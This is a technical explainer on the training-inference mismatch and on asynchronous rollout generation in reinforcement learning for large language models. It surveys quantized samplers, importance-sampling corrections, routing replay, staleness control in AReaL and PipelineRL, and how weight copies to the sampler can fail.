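Many teams widen the gap by choosing to quantize the sampler, which means storing its numbers in 8 bits or fewer to speed up generation. In the lecture slides *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), Yao and colleagues report that generation took about 70% of the training time for a 32-billion-parameter model, so teams have a strong reason to speed it up. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the largest difference in a token's probability was about 0.4 normally and about 1.0 with an 8-bit integer (INT8) sampler. The largest difference also grew as answers got longer and as the sampler and trainer differed more in how they split the model across GPUs.

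In mixture-of-experts models, rounding errors can also change which weights process a token. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the router's choice. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs' logits in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In an ordinary ("dense") model, the differences were small and bounded, as expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small but a few were very large, and these outliers grew when the programs chose different experts in more layers.

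An average over tokens hides such outliers. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines the sentence "The problem states that there exist real numbers", which Qwen3-8B, a dense model, wrote about a competition problem. The sampler and the trainer computed nearly the same probabilities at most positions, but at the word "that" the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line.

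### How small errors add up

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so errors in log-probability add. If each token has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$. A one-standard-deviation error then changes the answer's probability by a factor of about 2.7, even though each token's probability is typically off by only about 1%.

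Errors that tend to have the same sign add up much faster than errors that partly cancel. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a log-probability error of about 0.02 per token with a sampler quantized to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. On long answers the total came to 8.9, which means the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for the whole answer differed by a factor of about 7,000.

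*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length. One factor of length comes from adding up the errors of individual tokens. The other arises because each token depends on the text before it, and the two programs' distributions over that text drift further apart with every token. This is a worst-case bound, so real errors may grow more slowly, but it suggests that long reasoning is riskier than short answers.

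### How the mismatch biases training

Let $p$ be the trainer's distribution and $q$ the sampler's. The policy gradient should average over answers from $p$, but the answers come from $q$:

$$\text{intended: }\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{computed: }\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big]$$

Training is therefore off-policy even if the sampler receives new weights after every step. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Marek and Ryabinin split the computed update at a single position in the text into two parts. With $s=\nabla\log p$ for the sampled token,

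$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. When $p$ and $q$ are the same, the average of $s$ is zero, and so is the drift. Otherwise, the drift moves the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's where the expected reward is positive and away from them where it is negative.

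Suppose there are two tokens, A and B. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives A 0.52. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so the average update should be zero. As in the KL example, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to A's logit is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The average update is therefore $0.52\times0.5-0.48\times0.5=+0.02$, and A becomes more likely. The trainer then copies its weights to the sampler. If the sampler's probability for A is still too high by about as much as before, the next update makes A more likely again.

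This feedback would explain why rounding errors can harm reinforcement learning even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, which is a far larger mismatch. In supervised fine-tuning the model approaches a fixed target, while in reinforcement learning the target moves with the policy.

GRPO's subtraction of the group average reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages sum to zero over all the answers to a prompt, but not over the answers that share a beginning, because a promising first half has a positive expected advantage and a first half with a mistake has a negative one. When Marek and Ryabinin deliberately perturbed the sampler's weights, training was most stable with group-centred rewards and least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, as this account predicts.

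### A baseline without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* removes the mismatch to test how much harm it does by itself. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampler that uses the same model code as the FSDP trainer, with kernels that add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size. VeXact's log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

The first comparison between VeXact and vLLM trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Both runs used the same learning rate, data and loss, so those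 settings alone can't explain the collapse. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

### Which old probability to use

PPO and GRPO add a complication, because their importance ratio needs each token's probability under the old policy, and there are now two candidates. The trainer can *recompute* it by running the finished rollout through the old weights, or it can *bypass* that step and use the number the sampler recorded:

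$$\rho^{\text{recompute}}=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}},\qquad\qquad\rho^{\text{bypass}}=\frac{p_\theta}{q_{\text{old}}}$$

When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, every ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step, however large the mismatch with the sampler. The usual check on the ratios therefore passes, as it also does when the trainer leaves the temperature out of both probabilities. The ratio measures how far the trainer's policy has moved, but the loss doesn't account for the data having come from a different distribution.

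Bypass uses the right denominator, but numerical error can then trigger PPO's clipping before the policy has changed. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.65, the ratio is 1.3 before any update. If the advantage is positive, clipping removes the token's gradient. Yao and colleagues raise this objection to bypass in their slides.

Neither recomputation nor bypass worked with vLLM in the VeXact team's GRPO experiments on Qwen3-1.7B. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better with two more random seeds, with a small Llama model, and with a second dataset.

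In the recomputation run, the logged KL divergence was still close to the VeXact baseline after 700 steps, when the reward had already fallen by half. It did not reveal the problem because the code computed it from the recomputed ratio, which compares the trainer with an earlier version of itself, not with the sampler.

The failure of bypass is harder to explain. The team suggests that the optimizer raises the reward under the trainer's arithmetic in ways that don't carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising, because tokens share weights and an update for one token often moves another the wrong way. Someone should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it. The concern behind it is still reasonable, and *The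 Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that training should improve the sampler's policy rather than the trainer's.

### Truncated importance sampling

The textbook correction for data from the wrong distribution is to weight each token by $p_{\text{old}}/q_{\text{old}}$. In the two-token example, A gets a weight of 0.50/0.52 and B a weight of 0.50/0.48, and the average update is then exactly zero. The trouble is that a token the sampler thought very unlikely can get a weight of 100 and dominate the batch. Yao and colleagues therefore cap the weight, a method known as *truncated importance sampling* (TIS):

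$$\min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q_{\text{old}}},\,C\right)\times\big[\text{PPO's clipped term, with the recomputed ratio}\big]$$

A common value of $C$ is 2. In the formula, the capped weight handles the mismatch, and PPO's clip separately limits how far the policy moves. *QaRL* (2026), a method for quantized rollouts, separates the two factors in the same way. The formula adds little overhead, since the sampler has to record its probabilities and the trainer has to recompute the old ones, which many pipelines already do.

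Yao and colleagues first tried to repair the sampler. They patched vLLM to return the probabilities it had actually sampled from and to compute the final layer in 32-bit precision (FP32). This narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so they turned to TIS. It improved training on Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe, and on a 0.5-billion-parameter model it worked consistently where recomputation, bypass and uncapped weights did not. With TIS, a 32-billion-parameter run did as well with 8-bit rollouts as with BF16 rollouts, and better than a run with BF16 rollouts and no correction. TIS didn't always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the mismatch was smaller, but it did no harm. On easy school maths problems, the mismatch hardly seemed to matter even at 32 billion parameters.

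The cap takes only one line of code, but its size needs to be chosen carefully. Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, which averaged 28.9% on five maths tests before reinforcement learning. Training with a cap of 2 raised the average to 31.4%, while a seemingly more cautious cap of 1.13 lowered it to 8.9%.

Their explanation is that a ratio mixes up two things, the error and the model's confidence. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, then

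$$\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q_{\text{old}}}=p_{\text{old}}+(1-p_{\text{old}})\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

An error of $\varepsilon=1$ produces a ratio of 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 2.55 for one with probability 0.1. A fixed cap therefore cuts mostly tokens the model was unsure about, even if the sampler and trainer disagreed no more about them than about other tokens. The team's method, calibrated importance sampling, uses a cap of $1+2.3\,(1-p_{\text{old}})$, which is looser for less likely tokens.

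With that method, the cap for a token with a probability near 1 is so close to 1 that rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities trigger it. Without a small floor to prevent this, the average score dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%, lower than with no correction.

### Masking tokens and rejecting answers

A trainer can also discard suspicious data instead of reweighting it. IcePop removes any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval, while other methods evaluate the answer as a whole.

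Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned to whole-answer masking after four GRPO runs collapsed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools over several turns, with 1,024 rollouts per step and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Performance improved steadily in each run for a while before the gradients exploded. The usual remedies failed. Reuse of old data could not be the cause, because two of the set-ups made only one update per batch, so the team began to suspect the underlying software.

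They argued that weighting tokens one at a time corrects each token's probability given the preceding text, but does not correct for the sampler having written that text too. Multiplying all the token ratios in an answer corrects for both. The product is unbiased, but its variance can grow exponentially with the answer's length, as Li and Liu (2025) show. Their group caps the product or, in the masking version, drops any answer whose product exceeds a threshold.

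Long answers can exceed a threshold on the product even when every token's ratio is close to 1. If every token's log-ratio is 0.001, each ratio is off by only about 0.1%, but the product over 10,000 tokens is about 22,000. A later variant uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which in this example is about 1.001 regardless of length. Liu, Li and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted the geometric version, and that the group's methods have also been built into verl and slime.

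No single correction performs best in every comparison. Yu, Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems with three seeds each. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, in percent.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
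| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio, no cap | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token ratio capped at 2 (TIS) | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Whole-answer masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated cap came first each time, but on the two larger models most of the gaps were no bigger than the variation between seeds. Token masking clearly beat TIS only on the smallest model. Zhang, Li and colleagues found the opposite in longer runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model, where token-level TIS was the only correction that prevented a collapse. Most of the others delayed the collapse, but it was then worse than with no correction.

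The VeXact team had a run with no mismatch to compare against, and the correction that came closest to it combined TIS with whole-answer rejection. In these experiments, rejecting answers based on the ratio between the two programs, $p_{\text{old}}/q_{\text{old}}$, worked better than using the bypass ratio, which also includes changes in the policy itself. The combination is a sensible default, since TIS handles isolated bad tokens and rejection handles answers with many small errors. However, it discards rollouts that took a lot of compute to generate, and without a mismatch-free run for comparison, a team has little basis for choosing the thresholds.

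### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's method corrects the drift directly. In the two-token example, the average of $s$ under the sampler is +0.02, so the trainer subtracts 0.02 from every token's $s$ before multiplying by the reward. The average is then zero, as it would be with no mismatch, and the method introduces no large weights.

The exact calculation requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. The sampler therefore records probabilities for only its 128 most likely tokens at each position, and the trainer's rescaled probabilities fill in the rest. This approximation matched the exact version in the team's tests, and training time stayed within 1% of normal.

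The experiments used a severely quantized sampler so that differences between methods would appear within a few hundred steps. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With the sampler's cache of earlier computations also reduced to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps and token masking collapsed later, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. With an INT8 sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, TIS reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

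These results show which methods still work under extreme errors, but they are less informative about ordinary BF16 runs, whose mismatch is much smaller. Score centering and importance sampling performed about equally under the mildest mismatches the team created, and score centering does worse when the sampler's weights are badly out of date.

### Higher precision and identical kernels

All of these corrections leave the mismatch in place and adjust the update. The alternative is to make the two programs compute the same probabilities. The easiest thing to try is changing the number format, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes. FP16 has 16 bits, like BF16, but uses three more of them for precision, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller. That leaves fewer bits for range, so FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and very small gradients can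 round to zero unless the trainer scales up the loss.

FP16 reduces the mismatch substantially, but it may not prevent a collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues switched their Qwen3-4B-Base run to FP16, and it collapsed much as it had in BF16. In the comparison of mixture-of-experts models, FP16 gained at most 0.3 points over no correction. That is unsurprising if the worst errors occur when the sampler and trainer select different experts, because a finer format makes near-ties between experts rarer but doesn't ensure that both programs break them the same way.

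Kernels with a fixed order of addition, known as *batch-invariant* kernels, remove one source of error completely. Removing the rest, as VeXact does, also requires the sampler to use the trainer's model code. Batch-invariant kernels are slower, because fast kernels gain speed partly by dividing up the work differently for each batch size, and they have to be written and maintained for every type of layer. VeXact recovers some of the lost speed with standard techniques for serving models, but its developers present it mainly as a diagnostic tool. Kernel designers are working to reduce these drawbacks, and bit-for-bit agreement may become practical for ordinary training.

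Until then, a production system is likely to combine several partial fixes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which generation and training share one engine and one set of weights, so there is no separate quantized copy. Both compute the final logits in FP32. Their probabilities still differ slightly because generation and training call different kernels.

### Replaying the choice of experts

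For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can avoid the largest errors by sending each token through the same experts the sampler used. The sampler records these experts for each token in each layer. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced this method as *rollout routing replay*.

An earlier method, sometimes called recompute routing replay, instead records which experts are chosen when the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, and reuses those choices during the updates. This keeps the choices steady while the weights change, but it doesn't address disagreements between the trainer and the sampler. It has no effect if there is only one update per batch. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) labels the rollout version R3 and the earlier one R2. A team that turns on "routing replay" in a configuration file needs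 to know which of the two it is using.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls rollout replay the most important change for stable reinforcement learning on this type of model. ZAYA1-8B's router picks one expert per layer, and the recorded choices are packed into the same batch as the token numbers, so they need no separate transfer. A model with 48 layers and 8 active experts per layer needs to store only 384 small integers per token, or about 4 megabytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

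*PR2* (2026) points out that the router keeps learning, so after several updates on one batch, replay may use experts that the current router would no longer choose, and that the gradient's error grows with this mismatch. Replay also doesn't remove ordinary rounding errors, so it complements TIS rather than replacing it.

### Numerical error or an optimization problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on how training proceeds. Their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed at about step 300, and the measured mismatch rose sharply at the same time. The gradients had also been growing, although they should shrink as a model fits its training data, and the team took this as a sign that the gradients contained more noise than signal. When they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low. Rounding errors unrelated to training would not respond to the learning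 rate, so they concluded that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where the sampler and the trainer disagree more.

Training at a tenth of the speed takes a lot of compute, so they looked for a sign of when to slow down. In their runs, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, long before the collapse. They propose multiplying the step at which this happens by about 1.8 and halving the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened at about step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving every 250 steps only delayed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened at step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models alone, so it may not suit others.

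The VeXact experiments are strong evidence against the idea that optimization alone causes the collapse. When the researchers removed only the numerical differences and kept the learning rate the same, training no longer collapsed. Marek and Ryabinin found similar evidence by deliberately perturbing the sampler. TIS was stable with the smallest perturbation, but collapsed at about step 180 with a larger one and at about step 40 with the largest. Because the collapse came sooner when the artificial error was larger, the error must have contributed to it.

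Both sides can be right if the mismatch works through the feedback loop described above. Numerical error persistently distorts the updates by a small amount, and the learning rate determines how far each distortion moves the policy. Removing the error stops the loop, and smaller updates slow it down. This would also explain why some teams train successfully with FP8 samplers while others see BF16 runs diverge, since a mild error may take thousands of steps to destabilize training.

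It is less clear whether the numerical error itself grows. Li, Zhou and Lan found that it didn't. They separated the total error into two parts by running the trainer once more with the sampler's exact weights:

$$\log p_\theta-\log q=\underbrace{(\log p_\theta-\log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{lag of the sampler's weights}}+\underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log q)}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

The part of the gap due to numerical differences stayed near 0.02 per token with an FP8 sampler, while the part due to lag grew a hundredfold when the sampler kept its old weights. But these runs lasted only 40 steps and stopped before any of them collapsed. Zhang, Li and colleagues updated the sampler after every step, so outdated weights can't explain the growth they saw.

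Part of that growth may be an artefact of the measurement. They define the mismatch as the difference in log-probability for a whole answer, so it rises when answers become three or four times longer, even if the error per token stays the same. The ratios can also rise when a policy spreads its probability over more tokens, because the same error in log-odds changes an unlikely token's ratio more. Recording the error per token, in log-odds, throughout a long run up to a collapse would settle the question.

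### Symptom, measurement and check

The typical symptom is a reward that climbs for hundreds of steps and then falls. Exploding gradients may accompany the fall, follow it much later or never appear. A high learning rate, a flawed reward or outdated weights in the sampler can produce the same curve, so you can't identify the cause from the curve alone.

The mismatch can be measured as the difference between the log-probability the sampler recorded for a token and the one the trainer recomputes under the same model weights. The largest difference and the total per answer are worth logging along with the mean, because a few very wrong tokens barely change the mean. *Training Inference Mismatch*, a documentation page for the training framework Swift, describes a setting that logs such figures without correcting anything. One of them is the *effective sample size*, which is 1 when all the importance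 weights are equal and falls as they become uneven. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 30, it is 0.17, so a single bad token in a hundred can waste most of a batch.

To isolate the fault, an engineer can stop training, load one saved checkpoint into both programs, generate a few hundred answers and compare the probabilities. If both copies load correctly, outdated weights can't contribute to the difference. As a rough scale for dense models, Li, Zhou and Lan measured an average difference of less than 0.001 per token with a BF16 sampler and about 0.02 with an FP8 one. A much larger average suggests an ordinary bug, such as a missing temperature division. The engineer can then test three changes separately, in comparisons that take minutes each, to see whether turning off quantization, moving the final layer to FP32 or replaying the experts closes the gap.

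This procedure finds the source of the mismatch but doesn't prove that the mismatch ruined the run. To prove that, the engineer has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline, using a sampler that matches the trainer exactly and leaving every other setting unchanged. For a small model, the engineer can generate samples with the trainer's own code, though this is slow. Lowering the learning rate is much easier and may well rescue the run, but it would also reduce the effects of several unrelated faults, so a recovery would be weak evidence about the cause.

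## Asynchronous generation and copying weights to the sampler

The sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even when they hold the same weights, and in most large runs the weights differ too. Some of this difference is deliberate, because letting the sampler run a few updates behind the trainer keeps expensive GPUs busy. Accidental differences also arise because copying billions of numbers from one program to another can go wrong without raising an error.

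### Why generation and training overlap

In a synchronous run, the trainer waits until the sampler has finished the whole batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 28 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens. In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents synchronously and found that the trainer's GPUs sat idle for 49.5% of each step.

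Much of the waiting is for a few long rollouts. The *AReaL* conference slides give the example of a batch in which most rollouts take 10 minutes and one takes two hours. Adding GPUs doesn't help much, because the model still has to write the longest rollout one token at a time. GPUs are also inefficient when they have only a few rollouts left. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the total generation speed of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128.

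An asynchronous run lets the sampler start new rollouts while the trainer works on finished ones. Suppose the sampler can write four rollouts at a time, each update uses four rollouts and takes 10 minutes, and copying the weights takes no time. The first rollout takes 40 minutes and each of the others takes 10.

The synchronous run takes 40 minutes to generate its first batch and 10 to train on it. The next two batches contain only short rollouts, so each takes 10 minutes to generate and 10 to train on. In the asynchronous run, three of the sampler's four slots finish a short rollout every 10 minutes while the fourth generates the long one. The trainer starts its first update at minute 20, when it has enough finished rollouts.

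| Update | Synchronous run finishes it at | Asynchronous run finishes it at | Staleness of the four rollouts in the asynchronous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 70 minutes | 40 minutes | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 90 minutes | 50 minutes | 2, 2, 1, 1 |

The asynchronous run is 1.8 times as fast because its sampler is always busy, while the synchronous run uses 42% of its sampler's capacity. The drawback is staleness. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates made since the version of the weights that generated it. When the third update starts, at minute 40, two of the short rollouts have a staleness of 1 because they began at minute 30, after the first update. The other two rollouts have a staleness of 2 because they began with the original weights.

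*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up during generation from staleness that builds up while a finished rollout waits for the trainer. In the example, the long rollout was still being generated during both updates, while the short one finished during the first update and waited through the second. The paper's method filters out rollouts that are too stale, which improved results on maths problems and kept most of the time saved by asynchronous generation.

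Asynchronous generation also changes the order of the data. The first two updates contain no long rollouts, and hard problems tend to need long answers, so an asynchronous run trains on easy problems first, and its data for hard problems is the oldest.

### AReaL

*AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs generation and training on separate GPUs and uses three-quarters of the GPUs for generation. A controller sends prompts to the sampler, passes each finished rollout to a program that scores it, and stores the result in a buffer. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough data, and uses each rollout once.

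When new weights are ready, AReaL interrupts every rollout in progress and the sampler loads the weights. The sampler's attention cache holds intermediate results (keys and values) that the old weights produced for every earlier token, so the sampler discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights. It then continues each rollout from where it stopped. One rollout can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Compared with waiting for the longest rollout to finish, interrupting raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

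To limit staleness, the controller checks a rule before it starts a new rollout:

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts started so far, including the new one, $B$ is the number per update, $i$ is the number of updates made, and $\eta$ is the staleness limit. If the trainer used rollouts in the order they started, rollout $N$ would enter the batch trained after $\lfloor (N-1)/B\rfloor$ updates, so the rule compares that number with $i$. With $\eta=0$, the run is synchronous. With $\eta=1$, the sampler in the example could start only eight rollouts before the first update, and two of its slots would be idle from minute 20 to minute 30. With $\eta=2$, the sampler would never wait.

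The rule counts rollouts but doesn't check each one's age, so a very long rollout can exceed the limit. If the long rollout in the example took 60 minutes and $\eta$ were 1, other rollouts would fill the first two batches and the long one would enter the third with a staleness of 2.

AReaL also changes PPO's objective. In ordinary PPO, the policy that generated the data is also the centre of the clipping range. Fu and colleagues separate the two roles:

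$$\frac{p_{\text{prox}}}{p_{\text{gen}}}\,\min\big(u\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),\qquad u=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the token's probability when the sampler drew it, $p_{\text{prox}}$ is its probability under the trainer's weights just before the current training step, and $p_\theta$ is its probability now. Suppose the sampler drew a token with probability 0.30, later updates raised that to 0.50, and the advantage is +1. Ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 1.67, above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing. Under the new objective, $u$ starts at 1 and the token contributes with a weight of 1.67. The clip now limits how far the policy moves from where it was just before the training step, rather than from the older policy that generated the token. The formula resembles truncated importance sampling without the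 cap, and Hugging Face reports that AReaL's code now caps the weight at 5.

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with different staleness limits:

| Staleness limit | AIME 2024 score, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024 score, separated objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
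| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the separated objective, the score stays steady until the staleness limit reaches about 8, then falls. Ordinary PPO gets worse much sooner, but unevenly. Its score is far lower at a limit of 4 than at 16, which suggests that one run went badly wrong, so the exact figures in that column deserve little weight. A small limit is enough to get much of the speedup. Training throughput rose from 129,000 tokens per second with no staleness to 269,000 with a limit of 1, and stayed below 400,000 at every limit.

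AReaL's headline speedup of 2.77 times is over its own synchronous version, with training times of 14.8 and 41.0 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The speedup over verl, a synchronous framework, is 2.3 times for the same model, based on an estimated 33.6 hours for verl, and 1.5 times for a 32-billion-parameter model. The asynchronous and synchronous versions of AReaL reached nearly the same scores.

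### PipelineRL

PipelineRL sends new weights to the sampler after every optimizer step. The sampler pauses between two tokens, loads the weights, and continues the same rollouts. Unlike AReaL, PipelineRL keeps the old attention cache. The model therefore computes the next token by applying the new weights to cached results from the old ones, which doesn't match any saved version of the model.

Piché and colleagues tested whether this matters by replaying updates from saved checkpoints at three stages of training. They measured how far the resulting text distribution was from that of the newest weights. Keeping the old cache gave only a slightly higher KL divergence than recomputing it, and both methods were much closer to the newest policy than generating rollouts entirely with old weights. The rollouts were at most 2,048 tokens long, so the result may not hold for much longer ones.

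The maximum staleness in PipelineRL depends on how long generation takes relative to training:

$$g_{\max}=\left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}}\right\rceil$$

If the longest rollout takes 40 minutes and the trainer finishes an update every 10, the rollout's first token can be four updates old when the trainer uses it, while its last token is nearly current. Moving GPUs from generation to training increases staleness, because it shortens $t_{\text{train}}$ and also lengthens $t_{\text{gen}}$ by giving each remaining sampler more rollouts to handle at once.

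The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with 128 GPUs and capped importance weights at 5. PipelineRL reached a given reward in about half the time of a conventional run that made 32 updates on each large batch of rollouts. This was the largest number of updates that kept conventional training stable, and training diverged with 64. The speedup is approximate because the team estimated the conventional run's speed from a smaller set-up.

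Some tokens were more than 50,000 samples behind, or about 49 updates. Yet the effective sample size, which falls when importance weights become uneven, was about the same as in a conventional run with only eight updates per batch. The number of updates is therefore a crude measure of staleness, because the harm depends on how far the policy has moved. In PipelineRL, only the early tokens of long rollouts are very old. AReaL's limits aren't directly comparable with these figures because they are in training steps, each of which contains several gradient updates.

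### Newer systems

By March 2026, the libraries in Hugging Face's survey mainly controlled staleness by discarding rollouts that were too old, limiting how many could wait in the queue, or reweighting old data in the loss, and they often combined these methods. AReaL had changed, and now lets rollouts in progress finish before it loads new weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists an overall speedup of 2.12 times for DORA, a system that trained a 560-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 accelerators.

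ThunderSync takes a different approach and removes the staleness. GRPO seems to need every reward in a group before the trainer can start, because each advantage depends on the group's mean and standard deviation. But the trainer can compute the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, $H_i$, as soon as that rollout is finished, and apply the advantages later:

$$g=\frac{1}{G\,\sigma}\Big(\sum_i r_i H_i-\mu\sum_i H_i\Big)$$

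$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The trainer only has to keep the two sums. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the formula gives $(H_1-H_2-H_3+H_4)/4$, the same result as waiting for the whole group. All rollouts in a batch come from one version of the policy, and the optimizer takes one step at the end.

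When Kang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on software tasks, ThunderSync reached the same test scores as synchronous training up to 1.9 times faster. With a budget of 128 GPU-hours, it also scored 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than a run with a staleness of one update. Fresher data may explain this, but scores at a fixed budget also depend on how many updates each system completed. The advantage may shrink when rollout lengths vary more, because the sampler still has to wait for the last rollout and the optimizer step. The experiments also used only one machine with eight GPUs.

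### How the copy goes wrong

All of these designs assume that the sampler loads the weights the trainer sends. If a copy fails, the sampler keeps using its old weights, with no limit on how stale they can become. If a copy only partly succeeds, the sampler runs a combination of weights that never existed in the trainer.

A weight copy can partly fail if tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) are missing or misnamed. Trainers often store the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer separately, while inference software merges them into one. Training wrappers may also add a prefix to every tensor's name. If the loading code skips names it doesn't recognise, those tensors keep their old values while the rest of the model changes. For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer also has to collect the experts' weights from many GPUs before sending them.

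Until recently, each framework had its own code for these conversions. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) introduced a standard interface with separate calls to start an update, send tensors, and finish. The trainer declares each tensor's name, shape and number format. The finishing call then does any remaining conversion, such as quantizing the new weights to FP8. An error in that conversion would leave the sampler with correctly named weights at the wrong precision or scale.

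Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains an adapter made of two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the model effectively uses $W+BA$. If the code sends only $W$ to the sampler, every transfer completes without error, but the sampler keeps running the starting model. In February 2025, *GRPO + PEFT + vLLM* (winglian, 2025) added code to TRL that merges the adapter into the base weights before sending them. The trainer must then undo the merge, because a merged layer in Hugging Face's PEFT library, which TRL uses for adapters, computes its output from the base weights alone, so $A$ and $B$ would receive no gradient. Some libraries send only the adapter, which Hugging Face says is about 50 megabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters or more.

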